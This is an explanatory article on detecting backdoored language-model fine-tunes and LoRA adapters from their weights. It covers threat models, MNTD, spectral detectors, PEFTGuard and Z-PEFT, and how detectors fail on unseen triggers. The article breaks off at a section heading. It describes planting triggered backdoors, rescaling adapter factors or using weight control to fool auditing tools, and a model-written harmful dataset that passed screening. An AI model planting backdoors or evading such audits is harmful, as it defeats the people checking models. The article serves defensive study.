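# Adversarial evasion of weight-based detectors and adapter explainers

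## What is an untrusted fine-tune, and why try to judge it by its weights?

An untrusted fine-tune is a language model that was made by training an existing model further and that comes from a source the user has no special reason to trust. Weight-based auditing means examining the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, to try to find out what the extra training did. Some auditing tools return a score for whether the model hides something harmful, while others describe in sentences what the model has learned.

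Such tools are needed because few organisations train a language model from nothing. Most take a base model, which a large developer has trained on a great deal of text, and train it further on their own examples so that it can, for example, draft legal letters or write code in the house style. The result is called a fine-tune, and many are shared publicly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the public model repository Hugging Face, found that 21 per cent of downloads went to models derived from another model by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and that 7 per cent went to models derived through at least two rounds of modification. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that applications often run on models fine-tuned by third parties, who may have built them maliciously.

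### Adapters and weight differences

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in them, and the result is a file as big as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They leave the original matrix W frozen and learn only a correction to it, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

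W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, so training adjusts 1/128 as many numbers. The correction BA is as large as W, but it can express less, because each of its 4096 columns is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs few independent directions of change, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. They also start B at zero, so the correction is zero when training begins, and everything in the final BA comes from fine-tuning.

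The small file that holds the B and A matrices is called an adapter, or a LoRA. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, adapting two kinds of matrix at rank 4 cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files of that size are easy to share, and by early 2026 Hugging Face hosted hundreds of thousands of them, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). That project collected public adapters for one popular base model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and discarded some because their matrices did not fit the base model listed for them, or because they contained extremely large or undefined values.

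A publisher can also add BA into W and release only the sum, W′. An auditor who has the same base model can then recover the weight difference, ΔW = W′ − W. This also works for a full fine-tune, except that the difference no longer has low rank. In both cases, ΔW contains every change the fine-tuning made to the model, though auditors may not be able to interpret it.

### Backdoors and why tests miss them

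Some harmful fine-tunes are easy to notice in ordinary use, but a backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target to the user's wrong answer, so the model learns to agree with the user when the phrase is present. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but with the phrase in front it answers Quito. When the backdoor works, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly every triggered question, while its accuracy on normal questions stays at about 88 per cent.

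Nothing in the normal answers points to the phrase. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. A tester may not need the exact phrase, since near variants of a trigger plausibly work too, but that hardly reduces the number of sequences to search. General test suites do no better. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that standard benchmarks did not separate a backdoored software agent from a clean one, even though the backdoored agent misbehaved on at least 99.6 per cent of requests that carried its trigger.

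Testing a fine-tune by chatting with it can miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger the tester doesn't know. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tunes that each kept bringing up one favourite topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message opened with the right numerical code. The researchers put 20 chat questions to each fine-tune and had a second model guess the topic from the answers. Without the code, the guesses scored 1.38 on a five-point scale. When the questions included the code, the guesses were about as good as those of the tool the researchers had built to read the fine-tunes, which scored 4.76.

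An auditor might inspect the training data instead, but people who download a model seldom have it, and even when it is available there may be too much to inspect. A company that holds the data can screen it automatically, but harmful data can pass the screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write harmful data that passed.

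That leaves the weights, which the auditor of a downloaded model always has. If the fine-tuning installed a backdoor, whatever responds to the trigger is somewhere in the weight difference, ΔW, and an auditor can look for it without guessing an input. Khilar adds that running a suspect model is a security risk, because it may misbehave on an input nobody has thought of, and that arithmetic on a file avoids this. But most of ΔW relates to the ordinary task or the base model. Khilar ranked the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acted on them, and the rankings for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. A tool therefore has to separate what is specific to one fine-tune from the large part that fine-tunes of the same base share.

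### Scores and sentences

A weight-based detector turns a model or adapter into a single number. The detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes a score between 0 and 1 from an adapter's matrices and flags the adapter if the score reaches a threshold. It never runs the model, so it is fast enough to screen a whole repository, but it doesn't show what a flagged adapter does or what triggers it.

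A describer answers in words. Goel and colleagues' tool is itself an adapter, which the auditor adds to the fine-tune before asking "What topic were you trained on?" The model then names a topic. Introspection adapters work the same way, but Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained them on a much wider range of behaviours. A describer of this type runs the suspect model, so it gives up the security advantage that Khilar values, but the auditor doesn't need to find the trigger. Its output is also more useful when it is right, because the auditor can test a specific claim.

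An AI that can detect a malicious fine-tune can't necessarily explain what it does. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes tests in which general-purpose AI models received other models' weights as plain text and could not run code. A fairly small one, Qwen3.8-27B, picked out a model that had been poisoned during its training in 23 of the 28 attempts it finished. But with pairs of adapters, one malicious and one mundane, the AI never worked out what the malicious ones did. And when OpenAI's Astra examined a model poisoned after its main training, it mostly concluded that the model had been taught to stop writing early, when the model actually wrote gibberish after a trigger word.

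Two rates measure how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of bad models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored adapters scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags every adapter that scores above a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three backdoored adapters (67 per cent) and flags one of the four clean ones (25 per cent). Raising the threshold to 0.65 clears the clean adapter, but the detector still misses the backdoored one at 0.4. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three backdoored adapters but flags the clean one at 0.6 again.

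Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the chance that a random bad model scores higher than a random clean one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the bad adapter scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the clean adapter scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

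Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report a perfect score of 1 for three families of base model, with no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in each. With only 50 clean adapters per family, however, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a detector would raise more than 11,000 false alarms on a repository with 200,000 clean adapters.

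The usual measure for describers is the verbalization rate, the share of answers that correctly name the implanted behaviour. It resembles a true positive rate. False positives are harder to measure, because a describer given a harmless model tends to report some behaviour anyway. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their describer has a high false positive rate, and that the behaviours it makes up tend to come from its own training examples.

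### When the attacker can act, and on what

All these figures depend on which bad models were tested. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used poisoned adapters that were not built to evade their detector, and they state that they assume an attacker who does not adapt to it. Someone who plants a backdoor for gain may well adapt to the detector.

Security researchers deal with this by writing down a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues wrote the guide after a series of proposed defences against doctored images had failed almost as soon as others tested them. With an untrusted fine-tune, the attacker's goal is fairly constant (to get a harmful behaviour past the audit), but attackers differ in when they can act, what they can change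 and what they know.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a password, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by probing the system, but the method itself does not qualify. They call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". This assumption is realistic for describers because Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, models and training data, so anybody preparing a malicious fine-tune of the same base can privately try the tool on it.

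The other two questions separate two situations that are easy to confuse. In the first, a provider runs the fine-tuning and the customer supplies only data. In the second, a firm downloads finished weights from a stranger. OpenAI has offered the first arrangement for GPT-4, as *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) notes, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) mentions a similar service for open models, Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker.

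| | A provider trains on a customer's data | A firm downloads a stranger's weights |
|---|---|---|
| When can the attacker act? | Before training | At any time up to publication, and afterwards if the file can still change |
| What can the attacker touch? | The training examples | The examples, the training method and the finished weights |
| What does the attacker know? | Probably the auditing method; perhaps not the provider's own copy of the tool | The method, and any tool that is public |
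| What does the auditor have? | The base model, the data and a record of the training | The file, and the base model if the label is right |

In the provider's case, every change to the weights comes from the provider's own training run. A customer can choose the data cunningly but can't set the weights directly. The stranger can, and because many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same outputs, the stranger can change the numbers an auditor will inspect without changing the model's behaviour. NIST partly captures this distinction with the terms data poisoning, where the attacker controls training examples, and model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. But it lists public fine-tuning services and openly available weights together as examples of "model control", which loses the distinction that matters most to an auditor. The same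 company can be in either situation. A cloud firm is in the first when it trains an adapter on a customer's data, and in the second when it hosts an adapter the customer trained elsewhere.

The developers of introspection adapters and their critics disagreed because they assumed different attackers. Shenoy and colleagues present the adapters as a way to audit fine-tuned models in general, and the main text of their paper has no separate statement of a threat model. The deliberate attack they test is on a provider's fine-tuning service, and it uses training data that is harmless or encrypted, so screening it reveals little. The critics considered a clinic that adopts a ready-made patient-intake model from a vendor who has trained it to steer patients towards the vendor's drugs. That vendor controls the weights, and the critics showed that an attacker with such control could defeat the adapter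 without changing what the model does. When they took the result to Keshav Shenoy, the first author, they learned that his team had been thinking of the provider setting. The customer never touches the weights in that setting, so the attack cannot take place.

Neither side was simply wrong by the rules of Carlini and colleagues. An attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not break the defence, though it may teach people something important about the limits of the defence's usefulness. This rule applies only if a threat model is stated. Without one, they argue, a security claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, and a claim that a defence is "robust" has this problem until somebody says who is attacking and what they can change. Khilar's threat model is short and explicit. The auditor has the suspect weights, a trusted copy of the base model and about five clean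 fine-tunes of it, but has no poisoned examples and may not run the suspect model. The attacker chooses the trigger, the behaviour and which parameters to train.

Defending against a stranger who controls the weights is at least as hard as defending against a customer of a fine-tuning service, if the auditor has the same information in both cases. The stranger could always run the provider's ordinary training on the same data and publish the result, so a tool that holds up against the stranger should also hold up against the customer. But a describer that catches every malicious customer may still give the clinic no useful information about a stranger's fine-tune.

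## How does a detector tell a backdoored model from its weights?

Most detectors learn from examples, because nobody can specify in advance what a backdoor looks like among millions or billions of weights. Researchers collect models, plant backdoors in some of them, label each model clean or backdoored, and train a classifier on the collection. This classifier is called a meta-classifier because each of its training examples is a whole model. Detectors of this kind differ mainly in what they compute from a model before classifying it.

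### MNTD and its shadow models

Today's weight-based detectors descend from MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). MNTD feeds a suspect model ten inputs and classifies its outputs. Later detectors kept the training scheme but classified weights instead of outputs.

The defender starts by training 4,096 small "shadow" models on the same task as the suspect, half of them clean and half backdoored. Since the defender doesn't know which backdoor an attacker would choose, the planted ones vary. For each bad model, a program draws at random a trigger pattern t, a mask m that sets the trigger's shape and position, a transparency α, a target label, and the share of training examples to poison. A normal input x then becomes

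x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

The trigger covers the input or blends with it where the mask is 1, and the input is unchanged where the mask is 0. A small opaque patch in one corner and a faint pattern over the whole image both fit this formula.

The ten probe inputs begin as random noise. Each shadow model processes them, and a small neural network, the classifier, predicts from the combined outputs whether the model is backdoored. Every step from probe to prediction is differentiable, so training can adjust the probes together with the classifier, moving them towards inputs on which clean and backdoored models give different answers. To check a suspect model, the defender only has to run the ten trained probes through it and classify the outputs.

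For the kinds of attack in the training mix, the average AUROC was over 0.97 across images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews, with the lowest figure, 0.89, for film reviews. The shadow models didn't have to be accurate. Xu and colleagues gave the defender only 2 per cent of the training data, and on one image task the clean shadow models were right 39 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the models under test, but the AUROC was still at least 0.92. For handwritten digits, preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each check then took about 3 milliseconds.

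Training on backdoored examples was important. A version of the detector that trained only on clean models and flagged anything unusual did no better than guessing in two of nine tests, though it was almost perfect in another.

### Why a backdoor might mark the weights

MNTD has to find inputs on which a backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one, and on most inputs the two behave alike. A detector that reads the weights avoids that search, but it works only if a backdoor changes the weights in a recognisable way. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect such a change, at least in image classifiers.

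The last layer of such a classifier has one row of weights for each class. The rest of the network turns an image into a list of features z, none of them negative, and the model scores each class by multiplying its row with z. When the model trains on an image, row i changes as follows:

W_i ← W_i + η(y_i − ŷ_i)z

Here η is the step size, y_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_i is the probability the model gave to class i. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so a row normally gains only from images of its own class. Poisoning changes this for the attacker's target class, because a stop sign with a sticker on it, labelled as a speed limit, still has most of the features of a stop sign. If the attacker poisons images of every class, the target row gains from the features of every class, and its average weight should rise above that of the other rows.

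The resulting test does not need to be trained on other models. It averages each row, takes the gap between the largest and second-largest averages, and divides it by the range of the averages. Averages of 1, 2, 3 and 7 would give (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.38, Fields and colleagues detected 98 per cent of the models whose trigger was a coloured polygon, at a false positive rate of 3.8 per cent. The test missed about a fifth of the models whose trigger was a photo filter that altered the whole image, at a false positive rate of 4 per cent. Scores tended to rise with the share of poisoned training data, as the argument implies.

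The argument applies only when a model has a fixed list of classes and the backdoor targets one of them. A language model that writes a paragraph of abuse after a trigger has no single target row, so detectors for language models mostly learn the backdoor's mark from examples instead of deriving it.

### Linear weight classification

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried about the simplest way of learning it. They treat every weight as a feature and fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

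p(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·θ + b))

where θ is the long list of the model's weights, c is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, while the training set may hold only a hundred or so models, so most of the weights have to go. The method first keeps the 25 tensors (blocks of weights) that classify best on their own. Within those, it checks how well each single weight separates the two groups, and keeps the 1,000 whose AUROC is farthest from 0.5 in either direction. It also rescales the tensors and, where all the models started from one base, subtracts the base weights.

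The order of the neurons also makes weights hard to compare across networks. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes the same function, but the numbers are in different positions. Networks that start from different random weights end up with unrelated orders, so the five-thousandth weight of one doesn't correspond to the five-thousandth weight of another. Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest, which keeps every value but discards its position.

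| Models | Starting weights | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, small photographs | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

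Sorting the weights makes the detector work when models start from random weights. But fine-tunes of a common base largely inherit its neuron order, so their neurons' positions carry information that sorting discards. Sorting cut the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.81 in one language round of the competition, though it made no difference to the official score in an image round. The default version therefore leaves the weights unsorted, which suits an auditor who knows the base model, as long as nobody has deliberately rearranged the neurons.

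That default version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six competition rounds. In the sixth, where the test models had different triggers from the training models, it scored 0.52. It generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same architecture to work well.

Huster and colleagues also found that poisoned image models did not have reliably larger weights than clean ones, although one might expect them to because they must react strongly to a small trigger. The two groups' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) overlapped so much that the average norm distinguished them no better than chance. A classifier given the norm of each tensor separately was right 64 per cent of the time, so the norms contain some information.

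### What the TrojAI programme found

The competition rounds came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden models and published the scores. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), covers two main strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, and it takes far more computation than weight analysis. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. They found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the auditor has a reference set.

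One team's detector computed simple statistics for each layer (the mean, the extremes, several norms, summaries of the singular values) and passed them to a standard classifier. Its AUROC varied by round, from 0.99 in the first round on malware detectors and 0.95 in a round on language models to 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in the third malware round. In most rounds, processing all the models took less than an hour in total, but the object-detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features.

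The report attributes the trouble with large models to spare capacity. A small network trained on a hard task uses nearly all its capacity, so a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably. A large network on an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, and a backdoor can be spread across them as tiny changes. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, detection got worse as models grew. But Reese and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because larger models also produce more features, which means the classifier needs more training models, and because different architectures aren't strictly comparable. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern among question-answering models, where their detector did better on two simpler architectures than on the more complex RoBERTa.

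Another TrojAI team built classifiers that ignore neuron order by design. In a round where the models being checked were detectors of malicious PDF files, a classifier that used raw weights scored 0.80, while one that used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues scored 0.67. So a summary can lose useful information. But the raw-weight features for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, and a single matrix in an ordinary language model can have more entries than those ten layers combined.

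### Treating an adapter as a stack of images

The final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem and says that traditional detection has become computationally infeasible for them. Yet the reported scores of adapter detectors are nearly perfect on models with seven billion weights. Their task is easier in one respect, because an adapter contains only the changes made by fine-tuning. They have also mostly been tested on attacks that match the ones they were trained on.

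*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced PADBench, the largest collection for this purpose, with 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The triggers include rare letter strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a film, a particular sentence structure, and a biblical style of writing. Most of the backdoors produce something simple, such as a toxic reply or the answer "positive" for every film review.

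PEFTGuard examines the attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each layer has four large matrices, called query, key, value and output, and PEFTGuard uses the updates to the query and value matrices. It multiplies B and A to get the full update BA for each matrix, then stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the stack holds 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096 numbers, more than a billion numbers in all. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, shrinks the stack and classifies it. Because BA has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, one classifier can handle adapters of any rank.

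When the training and test adapters carried the same attack, accuracy was between 98.3 and 100 per cent across all eleven combinations of dataset and attack, and AUROC was at least 0.984. Results were similar on six other base models. Sun and colleagues also ran MNTD on two of the tasks. Its accuracy was 88 per cent on a small model that labelled film reviews, but only 51 per cent on Llama-2-7B adapters for following instructions, where the output is free text rather than a score for each class.

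The drawback is that the inputs are large. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) calculated that the inputs for 850 training adapters would take up about 3.3 terabytes of memory, so they had to load them from disk a few at a time.

### Why B and A are ambiguous and BA is not

It would save a great deal of space to classify B and A directly. The trouble is that many different pairs give the same adapter. Double every number in B and halve every number in A, and the product is unchanged. More generally, take any invertible r by r matrix G, where r is the adapter's rank, and replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A:

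(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA

The model uses only the product, so it behaves identically with either file, even though the two files may have no number in common. This is a bigger problem than neuron order, which has finitely many possibilities, because there are infinitely many choices of G and sorting doesn't help.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, measured how much the ambiguity hurts performance. They trained classifiers to infer, from an image generator's adapter, which facial attributes appeared in the adapter's training pictures. Three classifiers that read the raw factors had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.61, while two designs that allow for the ambiguity reached about 0.90. The raw factors did less badly in a second test, predicting an adapter's exam score, where predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.92 with the real scores, against 0.99 for the method Han and colleagues propose.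 Neither test involved backdoors, but a backdoor detector that reads B and A faces the same difficulty.

Some published features depend on the individual LoRA factors, A and B. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector whose features include the ratio of B's size to A's. Doubling B and halving A quadruples that ratio without changing the model. The ratio may still be informative in an adapter straight from ordinary training, because B starts at zero and its size reflects how far training has moved it.

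Singular values avoid the ambiguity. Any update of rank r can be written as a sum of r simple pieces:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and adds one direction to the output, u. All the directions have length 1, the v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The singular value σ measures the piece's strength. The spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest. It depends only on BA, so every pair of factors for the same adapter gives the same spectrum. Reordering rows or columns also leaves the spectrum unchanged, so neuron order doesn't matter.

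Computing the spectrum doesn't require the full product. A standard step called QR decomposition splits B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are at right angles and have length 1, and each R is only r by r. Then

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The outer matrices change directions but not strengths, so BA has the same non-zero singular values as the small matrix in the middle. For a rank-16 adapter, a program can compute them from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of one with nearly 17 million entries.

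### What a spectrum can reveal

Suppose two rank-4 updates have singular values (5, 1, 1, 1) and (2.65, 2.65, 2.65, 2.65). They are equally large overall, but the first puts most of its strength into one direction and the second spreads it evenly. Several statistics measure this difference.

| Statistic | Formula | (5, 1, 1, 1) | (2.65, 2.65, 2.65, 2.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Σσᵢ² | 28 | 28 |
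| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.12 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 1.07 | 1.39 |

Two weight matrices can have the same energy, which is the square of the Frobenius norm, so a detector that measured only size could not tell them apart. Stable rank can distinguish them because it is roughly the number of directions that carry significant strength. It is about one when a single direction holds nearly all the strength, and four when four directions share it equally. Entropy is highest when the strength is spread evenly across directions.

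The detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built uses 20 numbers per adapter, five for each of the four attention matrices: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy, and the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The adapters in their benchmark have rank 16 and are applied at layer 21, the layer the detector reads. For each family of base model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. They set the threshold on a validation set, a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. The perfect test scores came from new adapters with the same two kinds of trigger, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". An earlier version of the detector merged the four matrices and had only five features, and *Z-PEFT* compares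 its method with that version.

None of the five statistics would have been enough alone. The Frobenius norm was the weakest, with an average AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.61 depending on the model family. The largest singular value was not much better, while concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83. The weak results for the two measures of size fit what Huster and colleagues found, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that simple norms of BA perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The choice of adapters probably explains the disagreement. That paper's result comes from a single cohort whose members differ in their random seeds, where a small but consistent difference in size would stand out. The clean adapters in the other benchmark come from eight datasets, ranging from coding to film reviews, and ordinary variation between tasks could easily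 hide such a difference.

*Z-PEFT* keeps much more detail. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and a backdoor may affect only some of them. Pitzalis and colleagues split each update into one block per head and compute 16 numbers for each block: the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including those in the table. They do this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two. This gives about 49,000 numbers for Llama-2-7B, roughly 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. The classifier is again a logistic regression. In one experiment, feature extraction and training took 31 minutes, while PEFTGuard reached its 24-hour limit before finishing three passes through the data.

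On PADBench adapters of the kinds it was trained on, *Z-PEFT* had an AUROC of 0.9986 and an accuracy of 97.9 per cent. The accuracy figure overstates how well the detector would do in practice, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the actual number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor of a real repository wouldn't know. They disclose this and recommend the AUROC as the main measure.

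### The concentration hypothesis

Both spectral detectors rely on the idea that a typical backdoor links a narrow condition to a simple response. Pitzalis and colleagues add that a model often learns the backdoor from a few influential examples, and that the backdoor has to override the model's usual behavior, while ordinary fine-tuning makes milder changes. One input direction for the trigger and one output direction for the response might then account for most of the weight update, which would give the update one large singular value.

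The most direct evidence comes from a test on Llama adapters whose backdoor makes the model write "HACKED". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in the output-matrix update and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it promoted most. For clean adapters, the list contained no tokens from the "HACKED" family. When 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the first such token ranked about fifth on average, and at 3 per cent it ranked about tenth. At 1 per cent, the list usually contained none. The detector still made no errors on a test set that covered the same range of poisoning rates, so it doesn't depend on the backdoor's response appearing in the list.

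A clean fine-tune can also be narrow, for example when it only teaches the model to answer "positive" or "negative". If concentration reveals backdoors, clean and backdoored adapters should be harder to tell apart on such narrow tasks, and the *Z-PEFT* results show a slight sign of this. The AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 for adapters that classify news or film reviews, and exactly 1 for nearly all the adapters that follow general instructions. However, the difference is small, and the two groups also have different backdoors.

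However, concentration was the most useful statistic only for Qwen; it was kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also had to score each statistic ignoring its direction, because a value that is higher in backdoored adapters for one model can be lower for another, which should not happen if backdoors always worked by concentrating the update. It is also unclear where the signal lies. Late layers gave much clearer separation than early ones in their experiments, while Pitzalis and colleagues found that no single layer or head dominated their classifier's decisions.

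Concentration is probably a real tendency, at least for backdoors with a short, fixed response, but an auditor can't rely on it to judge any adapter without training examples. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared adapters across the three families, the base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. So for every new family, someone has to train and label a new set of clean and poisoned adapters before using the detector.

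## Do detectors catch attacks they were not trained on?

Adapter detectors get their near-perfect scores mostly in tests on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but a real auditor doesn't know which kind to expect. If a detector misses an attack because it wasn't trained on that kind, an attacker can evade the detector without knowing it exists.

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, which classifies an adapter's full updates as a stack of images, on adapters that sort news stories by topic. Each backdoored adapter had one of four triggers from PADBench: the fixed sentence, the rare strings, the sentence structure or the biblical style. The researchers trained the detector on backdoored adapters with one trigger and tested it on those with each of the others. Half of the test adapters were clean, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

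| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare strings | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% (0.996) | 54.3% (0.851) | 54.3% (0.892) | 64.3% (0.965) |
| Rare strings | 50.0% (0.670) | 100% (1.000) | 50.0% (0.722) | 50.0% (0.662) |
| Sentence structure | 61.3% (0.845) | 56.7% (0.828) | 99.3% (0.998) | 95.3% (0.986) |
| Biblical style | 50.0% (0.718) | 50.0% (0.795) | 50.0% (0.849) | 100% (1.000) |

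Accuracy was between 50 and 64 per cent in eleven of the twelve tests on an unfamiliar attack. In the twelfth, the detector trained on the sentence-structure trigger recognised the biblical-style trigger 95 per cent of the time. This may be because both triggers rewrite the whole text instead of inserting something into it, but the detector trained on the biblical style did no better than chance on sentence structure.

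The attacks differed only in their trigger. The base model, the task, the proportion of poisoned data, the backdoor's answer ("World") and the clean adapters were the same throughout. Even so, judged by accuracy, PEFTGuard learned to recognise only the attack it was trained on.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

The AUROC figures are much better than the accuracy figures because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the adapters, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging them. Suppose a detector scores three backdoored adapters 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and three clean ones 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. Its AUROC is 1, because every backdoored adapter scores higher than every clean one. But if it flags only scores above 0.5, it misses all three backdoored adapters, and its accuracy is 50 per cent.

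Something like this probably happened to PEFTGuard. The detector trained on the fixed sentence had an AUROC of 0.965 on the biblical style but an accuracy of only 64 per cent. If it still classified every clean adapter correctly, it caught about 29 per cent of the backdoored ones. The unfamiliar backdoors were apparently similar enough to the familiar ones to score higher than most clean adapters, but usually not high enough to reach the threshold.

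So the attacks have something in common, but an auditor can use it only for some jobs. The ranking is enough for an auditor who has time to examine the 20 most suspicious adapters in a repository. But accepting or rejecting a single adapter requires a threshold, which the auditor can't adjust to an attack that nobody has seen.

Sun and colleagues largely solved the problem by training on three attacks at once and adding two techniques. The first, contrastive learning, trains the classifier to represent adapters similarly if they share a label and differently if they don't. The second averages the weights of three classifiers trained on the same data. Accuracy on the attack left out of training rose to between 90 and 95 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. In three of the four combinations, accuracy on the attacks used in training was slightly lower than before, at 93 to 95 per cent.

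The separate tests of each technique show where the improvement came from. In these tests, sentence structure was the unfamiliar attack.

| Attacks in training | Contrastive learning | Classifiers averaged | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, biblical style | Yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| All three others | Yes | None | 68% | 0.972 |
| All three others | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
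| All three others | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| All three others | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points while the AUROC rose by only 0.02. The ranking was already good, and the changes mostly moved the backdoored adapters to the right side of the threshold. This is encouraging evidence that the attacks leave a shared mark, at least when the triggers are planted in the same task. But the scores for a fifth kind of attack might still fall on the wrong side.

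### Three detectors on the same unseen attacks

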